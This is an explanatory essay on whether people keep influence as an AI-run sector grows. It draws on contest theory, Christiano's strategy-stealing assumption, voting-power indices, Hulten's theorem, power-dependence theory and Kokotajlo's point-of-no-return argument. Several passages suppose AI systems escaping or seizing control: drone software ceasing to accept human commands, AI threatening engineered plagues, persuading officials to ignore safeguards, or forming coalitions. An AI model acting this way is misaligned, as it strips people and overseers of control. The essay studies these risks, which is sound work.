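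Gordon Tullock's standard model of a contest shows why cheaper weapons need not reduce spending. Two sides compete for a prize worth V. If one side has x weapons and the other has y, the first side's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here m measures how decisive an advantage is. When the sides are equal, one more weapon raises the chance of winning by m/(4x). Each side keeps buying until the value of that gain, mV/(4x), equals the price of a weapon, p. At that point its total spending, px, is mV/4. (This holds for values of m up to 2; beyond that, no such stable point exists.)

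The price of weapons does not affect how much each side spends. With m at 1 and a prize worth 100, each side spends 25. If weapons become a hundred times cheaper, each side still spends 25 but buys a hundred times as many, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

Contest goods could therefore change the nominal shares in the two-sector example. Suppose 5 of the 50 spent on AI output in the first year goes to weapons. At an elasticity of 0.5, spending on the other AI goods falls a hundredfold, from 45 to 0.45. Spending on weapons stays at 5, so the AI-run sector keeps about 10% of all spending, nearly all of it for weapons, instead of 1%.

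Constant spending is Trammell's middle case. Legal services might take a shrinking share, because once both sides have excellent lawyers, the evidence decides the case and more lawyers make no difference. Military spending might take a growing share if larger forces make luck less important. Suppose luck in battle is worth up to 5 units to either side. With forces of 10 and 11, the weaker side can easily win. With forces of 1,000 and 1,100, the lead is still 10%, but luck is too small to overcome it. Because coming second is worth nothing, each side then has reason to keep buying weapons no matter how many already exist.

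The table applies Tullock's formula to people who hold either 45% or 10% of the weapons.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with 45% | Chance of winning with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 25% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 12% | Under one in a billion |

A side's share of military capacity equals its chance of winning only when m is 1. When m is 10, the difference between 45% and 55% matters far more than the difference between 10% and 30%, because a side with either 10% or 30% is almost certain to lose.

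Trammell supposes that wars are decisive, and history only partly supports this. Russia spent about 11 times as much as Ukraine on its military in 2021, according to SIPRI, yet failed to take Kyiv the following year. Kitchen argues that superior military power isn't generally decisive, either in war or in peacetime competition, and notes that nuclear-armed states have avoided using significant force against each other despite serious disputes. A country that can destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked gains little from doubling its arsenal. If people kept some equally reliable way to disable AI systems, a small share of military capacity might be enough.

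But human limits kept the forces in past wars fairly small and error-prone. Trammell's point is about what happens as the machines multiply, so past victories by weaker sides can't rule it out.

### From rival states to people and AI systems

Two rival states have separate armies, treasuries and territories, so an analyst can count each side's weapons before a war. People and AI systems in one country would share all three. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones under human officers, all running software from one supplier. People appear to control every drone before a conflict, but they would lose control of them all if the software stopped accepting their commands. The human-run share could therefore drop from 100% to zero in an afternoon, whereas figures for steel or population change slowly.

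A conflict between people with AI systems and people without them, or between factions that both have them, might be more likely than one between people and AI systems. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) assigns a country's whole population to its government's side, which is wrong in a civil war or a coup. A coup can succeed with a few battalions if the rest of the army waits to see who is winning.

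Distance between countries has no equivalent here either. In the textbook chapter's analysis, being neighbours was by far the strongest predictor of conflict, but people and AI systems in one country have no border between them. This closeness also gives people options that a foreign enemy lacks, such as disconnecting a data centre or refusing to repair a drone.

The arithmetic of upkeep still applies, since a side can fight only with what it has left after sustaining itself. So does the warning against treating a budget as a measure of strength. Kitchen's distinction between rank, the size of the gap and distance from the technological frontier is also useful. People would need to be ahead in a highly decisive contest, but to deter an attack they would need only enough force to make it not worthwhile, however far behind they were.

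Rivalry between states also affects the human-run share directly. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand military decisions to AI systems for fear of falling behind countries that do so first. If removing human pilots and approvals makes a force 10% more effective, its chance of beating an otherwise equal rival rises from 50% to 52% when m is 1, and to 72% when m is 10. A government might well give up two percentage points to keep soldiers who can refuse an order, but 22 points would be much harder to give up unless its rivals agreed to the same restriction and it could verify their compliance.

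## Whether influence follows from size

Much of the worry about a shrinking human-run sector relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Influence over what happens comes from resources, such as money, energy, machines and weapons.
2. A group's influence is proportional to its share of those resources.
3. Whoever holds the resources can use them for their own ends.

If all of this is true, people whose share falls from 50% to 1% keep a fiftieth of their influence. But the argument needs a definition of "share". In the second year of the two-sector example, at an elasticity of 0.5, the human-run sector has 99% of spending and 1% of real output at the first year's prices, so its influence can't be proportional to both.

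### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given the most careful version of the argument. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with equal resources has a comparable strategy for gaining about as much influence. The name comes from game theory, but people wouldn't need to take anything from the AI or watch what it does. If the AI could get rich by building solar farms, people with the same capital and equally capable AI systems could do so too.

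The influence people gain this way is flexible, so they can decide later how to use it. Flexibility is important because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI built to make paperclips already has a fixed goal. Savings are flexible in this sense, unlike a half-built monument.

Proportionality then follows from symmetry, as Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves. The players in such a game divide a fixed total, and swapping two players' positions only swaps their winnings. If the people split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and every group independently chooses its actions by the method the AI uses, then all hundred players can expect the same amount, and people can expect 99% of the total.

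The proof applies only to majorities. Taylor also describes a game in which every player picks a number, and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. If there are 100 numbers and 51% of the players secretly agree on one at random, each of the others has a 1% chance of guessing it, so the remaining 49% can expect at most 1% of the prize between them. A commenter on Taylor's post found games in which almost two-thirds of the players can't secure more than half, so even a large majority may get less than its share.

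The majority also needs to know how its opponents choose their actions. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so copying a rival's method of choosing actions is harder than copying a single action.

### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If nobody knows how to build an AI that pursues its owner's goals, people could own 99% of the world's computers and still be unable to use them for their own goals. Companies and governments can cause a milder version of this problem by pursuing whatever is easiest to measure. Property may also pass to later generations who want different things, though Christiano worries less about this and is inclined to trust them.

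Persuasion can change how resources are used without changing who owns them. If an AI does "whatever the owner wants", the owner can lose control of it to anyone who changes their mind. Some causes may also be easier to promote than others, which would favour people with simple ideologies over those with complicated values.

Several of the other failures affect whether influence is proportional to resources. An AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't threaten machines with one, although machines depend on fragile infrastructure. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't do the same. Reckless groups can take profitable risks that cautious ones avoid. AI systems with explicit goals might also form a coalition more easily than 99 groups of people would.

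People also want things other than long-run influence. If an AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything to the distant future and people devote a tenth of theirs, the AI provides 1 unit out of every 10.9 devoted to it, or about 9%. The list also includes the possibility that civilisations like ours might exist inside simulations, which Christiano thinks would make everything stranger without clearly breaking the assumption.

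Christiano concludes that the assumption is close enough to true to be useful, though not literally true. A majority also has options besides imitating a minority, such as taxing it or forbidding what it plans to do. Some readers took the same list as proof that the assumption is mostly false.

Wei Dai objected that an AI that leaves long-term planning to its users would lose to one that plans for itself. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may see that the program's pieces are better placed but can do nothing about it except let another program choose every move. Christiano replied that users don't need to understand the strategy, because they can ask for resources that will be useful later and for continued control over them, and the AI can work out the rest. Dai doubted that this would be enough, because users might not recognise which resources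 were valuable.

If Dai is right, people could keep their share of wealth by letting AI systems run their businesses, but this would shrink the human-run sector. If they kept making the decisions themselves, they would gradually lose that share. A measure of wealth would record the lost share but not the shrinking of the human-run sector.

### Votes and voting power

Influence may not be proportional to size even when the rules assign each group an exact weight. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 votes in a parliament, and a law needs 51. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can, so the party with 2 votes is as useful a partner as either of the others.

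The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures this. If parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's power is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. Here the second party to join always provides the winning votes. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power. *The Shapley-Shubik power index for weighted voting games* describes the belief that influence is proportional to voting weight as "natural but deeply misleading".

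Real legislatures have produced similar results. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describe a Canadian parliament in which the Liberals had 109 seats, the Tories 107, the New Democrats 31 and others 17. Any two of the three largest parties could form a majority, so those three had equal power. The other 17 members had none, because no coalition needed them. In the European Economic Community's council of 1958, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes, and most decisions needed 12. Every other country had an even number of votes, so a coalition without Luxembourg could never be exactly one vote short, and Luxembourg's 6% of the votes gave it no power over those decisions.

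Small changes can also leave a party with no power or give one party all of it. If the parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 raised the threshold for passing a law from 51 votes to 52, the smallest party would become powerless even though it still had two votes. If the threshold stayed at 51 and one large party took two seats from the other, that party could pass any law alone.

The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, which may be unrealistic. If two AI-run funds each held 49% of a company's shares and a human-run fund held 2%, the index would give each of the three funds a third of the power. But if both AI-run funds used copies of the same model and always voted together, the human-run fund would never decide a vote.

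### Small losses and complete withdrawal

Economists have a theorem that appears to support proportionality. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in a sector's productivity affects total output according to the sector's sales:

% change in total output ≈ (sector's sales / GDP) × % change in its productivity

If a sector has sales equal to 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by about 0.04%. This rule holds because prices in an efficient economy reflect what one more unit of each good is worth. The sales of different sectors can add up to more than GDP, because one firm's output is often another's input.

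Hulten's theorem is unreliable for large shocks. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) compares Walmart with American electricity production, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of GDP. The theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage, but a large loss of electricity would be far worse than a similar loss at Walmart, because most factories can't run without power, while shoppers can go to another store.

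Hulten's theorem underestimates the loss when a good is hard to replace, because it uses the sector's share of sales before the shock. A shortage of such a good raises its price by more than it reduces the quantity, so its share rises and each further loss does more harm. Baqaee and Farhi correct for this, in effect, by averaging the shares before and after the shock. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, their correction raises the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

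The two-sector example shows how far the estimates can diverge. At an elasticity of 0.5, total real output is proportional to:

H × Q / (H + Q)

H is human-run output and Q is AI output. In the second year, H is 1, Q is 100, and the AI-run sector receives 1% of spending. The table shows how total output changes if the AI-run sector then loses part of its output.

| AI output lost | Fall in total by Hulten's theorem | Fall with Baqaee and Farhi's correction | Actual fall in total |
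|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 8% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 14% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 6.6% | 26% | 91% |

For a loss of half, all three figures are close to the sector's 1% share of spending. A loss of 99% returns AI output to its first-year level and halves total output. If the AI-run sector shuts down completely, Q and total output are both zero.

Halving human-run output reduces total output by about 50%, which fits that sector's 99% share of spending. Shutting down either sector completely reduces total output to zero. The two sectors are therefore equally indispensable, even though the human-run sector receives 99% of spending and the other receives 1%.

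This result requires an elasticity of one or less. At an elasticity of 2, the human-run sector receives 9% of spending in the second year. Losing it would reduce total output by 17%, while losing the AI-run sector would reduce it by 99%.

The elasticity can also change over time. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies of supply chains that find elasticities well below one, and sometimes close to zero, over the few years of a business cycle. With more time, buyers can redesign their products or build new factories. Firms within one sector also replace each other more easily than sectors do. If one human-run bakery closes, its customers can go to another, but not if every bakery closes. People who wanted to gain leverage by withdrawing their output would therefore usually have to act together and get results before buyers adapted.

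### Who needs the output?

A strike that costs the whole economy a great deal may still give the strikers no leverage over the party they want to influence. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group, so saying that someone "has power" means little without saying over whom.

Emerson's theory rests on dependence. A depends more on B when A cares more about something B can provide, and less when A can easily get it elsewhere. B's power over A is equal to that dependence:

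power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The equation doesn't include B's size. Emerson left possessions such as wealth out of the general theory because a possession that matters in one relationship may be irrelevant in another.

The distinction matters most in Trammell's model of machines that build machines. By the fourth year of the worked example, human work receives 99.9% of spending. If all the performers, teachers and carers then went on strike, consumers would lose only about 6% of their total benefit, because machine-made goods provide the rest. The number of machines would keep growing by 40% a year, since building them takes no human work. The strikers would have some power over their audiences, pupils and patients, but none over machine production.

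The strikers might still influence the factory through its owners. A human owner who missed concerts badly enough could tell the managers to meet the strikers' demands, provided the owner really controlled the managers. A few human technicians whom the factory couldn't replace would have direct leverage over it, even if their pay was a negligible share of spending.

Leverage of this kind can be hard to see. Emerson defines power as the resistance that one party could overcome in another, so it shows only when someone makes an unwelcome demand. Twenty years without a strike wouldn't show whether the technicians could win one. When two parties depend on each other, each still has power over the other. A human-run power company and its only large customer, an AI-run data centre, could each do the other great harm, so both would have reason to be careful.

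Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, which gives the weaker one a reason to change the relationship. An AI-run factory that depended on human technicians could redesign its equipment to need fewer repairs, or buy repair robots. If the technicians were the weaker side, they could make themselves more valuable to the factory, or join with other workers so that it couldn't replace them.

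Technology would probably make the factory's options cheaper every year. A strike would also give the factory a stronger reason to buy the robots, so the technicians could weaken their position by using their leverage. Emerson's theory can't predict how quickly this would happen, because it grew out of research on small groups and gives only the direction in which each factor changes dependence.

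### How shrinking farm sectors gained protection

Farmers in rich countries are the best evidence that a group can gain political influence as its sector shrinks. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, report that farm and farm-trade policies caused an estimated 70% of the worldwide welfare cost of distortions to trade in goods in 2004, although farming accounted for only 6% of world trade and 3% of world GDP. When they wrote, the European Union's farm policy took 40% of the EU budget, though that budget is only about 1% of the members' combined income. Farm interests were also influential enough that the EU risked the collapse of a world trade round over farm reform.

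Rich countries increased protection and subsidies for farmers from the 1950s to the early 1980s, while farming's share of jobs and output fell. Many countries have since begun to reform these policies. Over the same decades, governments in many poor countries taxed farmers more heavily than other producers, although farmers made up a much larger share of the population than in rich countries. Newly independent African states, for example, taxed exports of plantation crops.

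Part of the usual explanation is that a small group is cheap to support. If 40% of workers farm and the government gives each of them $1,000, each of the remaining workers pays $667. If 2% farm, each of the others pays about $20. Protection that raises food prices also meets less resistance in a rich country, where households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. A 20% rise in food prices costs a household 10% of its budget if it spends half of it on food, but only 2% if it spends a tenth.

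A smaller group may also find it easier to organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that each member of a small group receives a larger share of the benefit from lobbying, and so has more reason to contribute. Farmers in rich countries also had more reason to seek support, because their incomes tended to fall behind those in the cities.

The cost argument also applies to people in a largely AI-run economy. In the two-sector example, giving people one unit of AI output would take all of the AI-run sector's output in the first year but only 1% in the second. Supporting people would then take such a small share that whoever controlled the AI-run sector would have little reason to oppose it.

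But low cost doesn't give governments a motive to support farmers. European farmers could vote, had well-funded organisations and could block roads with their tractors, and their governments wanted a secure supply of home-grown food. Many farmers in poor countries were scattered, poorly organised and unable to vote their rulers out. Governments taxed them even though they were numerous and produced something everyone needed.

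If elections still decided who governed, people could have the same advantage as Europe's farmers. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI-run firms and relied on automated police would risk much less by ignoring its citizens. By Olson's argument, a few AI-run companies could then have the advantage over people, because they would be easier to organise than billions of citizens.

Farm support also protected farmers' incomes more than it gave them influence over other policy. European farmers can defend their subsidies, but they don't decide how Europe develops its technology or armed forces. The farm case therefore gives more reason to hope that people could avoid absolute disempowerment than relative disempowerment.

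### Could people lose control before growth speeds up?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people could lose their influence before economic measures change, which would limit the use of those measures as a warning. The essay focuses on the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

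The point of no return could come before AI speeds up the whole economy, partly because of cost. AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can to speed up the whole economy, but a single brilliant system might be enough to become the real power behind a political faction, even if it cost $1 million a day to run. That is about $365 million a year, or roughly 0.001% of US GDP, which is too little to show up in any measure of the AI-run sector's size.

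New products also need testing, factories and customers, which can take years. Political and military takeovers can be quicker, and Kokotajlo notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might keep their best AI secret, in which case it could affect their rivals without affecting the economy. An AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring people who want more safeguards.

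Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. A commenter discussing *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the leading countries was a better guide than world growth and conceded that the precedent was weaker than it had seemed.

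Another objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should speed up first. Kokotajlo answered that faster growth might require automating roughly 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do so much could probably also do at least one of the things that would cause a point of no return. Christiano remained unconvinced after discussing the essay with him, partly because AI products might take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could then deploy each generation of AI widely enough to raise growth before a much better one arrived.

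In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett gave a reason to expect growth to lag. Technologies such as steam engines and computers required expensive reorganisation, which can reduce output at first. A period of disappointing growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI wasn't changing who had influence.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim the argument is conclusive and accepts that faster growth could come first. In the essay's comments, the threshold for a noticeable acceleration is growth of about 9% a year. US growth is still well below that, so the disagreement is not yet settled.

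The date of a point of no return is difficult to define because it depends on how hard people would try to recover. If they would never try, they might have passed it long before advanced AI existed, but if they were willing to shut down every data centre, it might come only after growth had become very fast.

Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a better indicator than world GDP because investors try to anticipate what AI will be able to do. But a company's value depends on the profits shareholders expect to receive, so a secret government system might not affect it. Share prices can also fall because of, say, high interest rates or too many unsold chips, without people regaining any influence.
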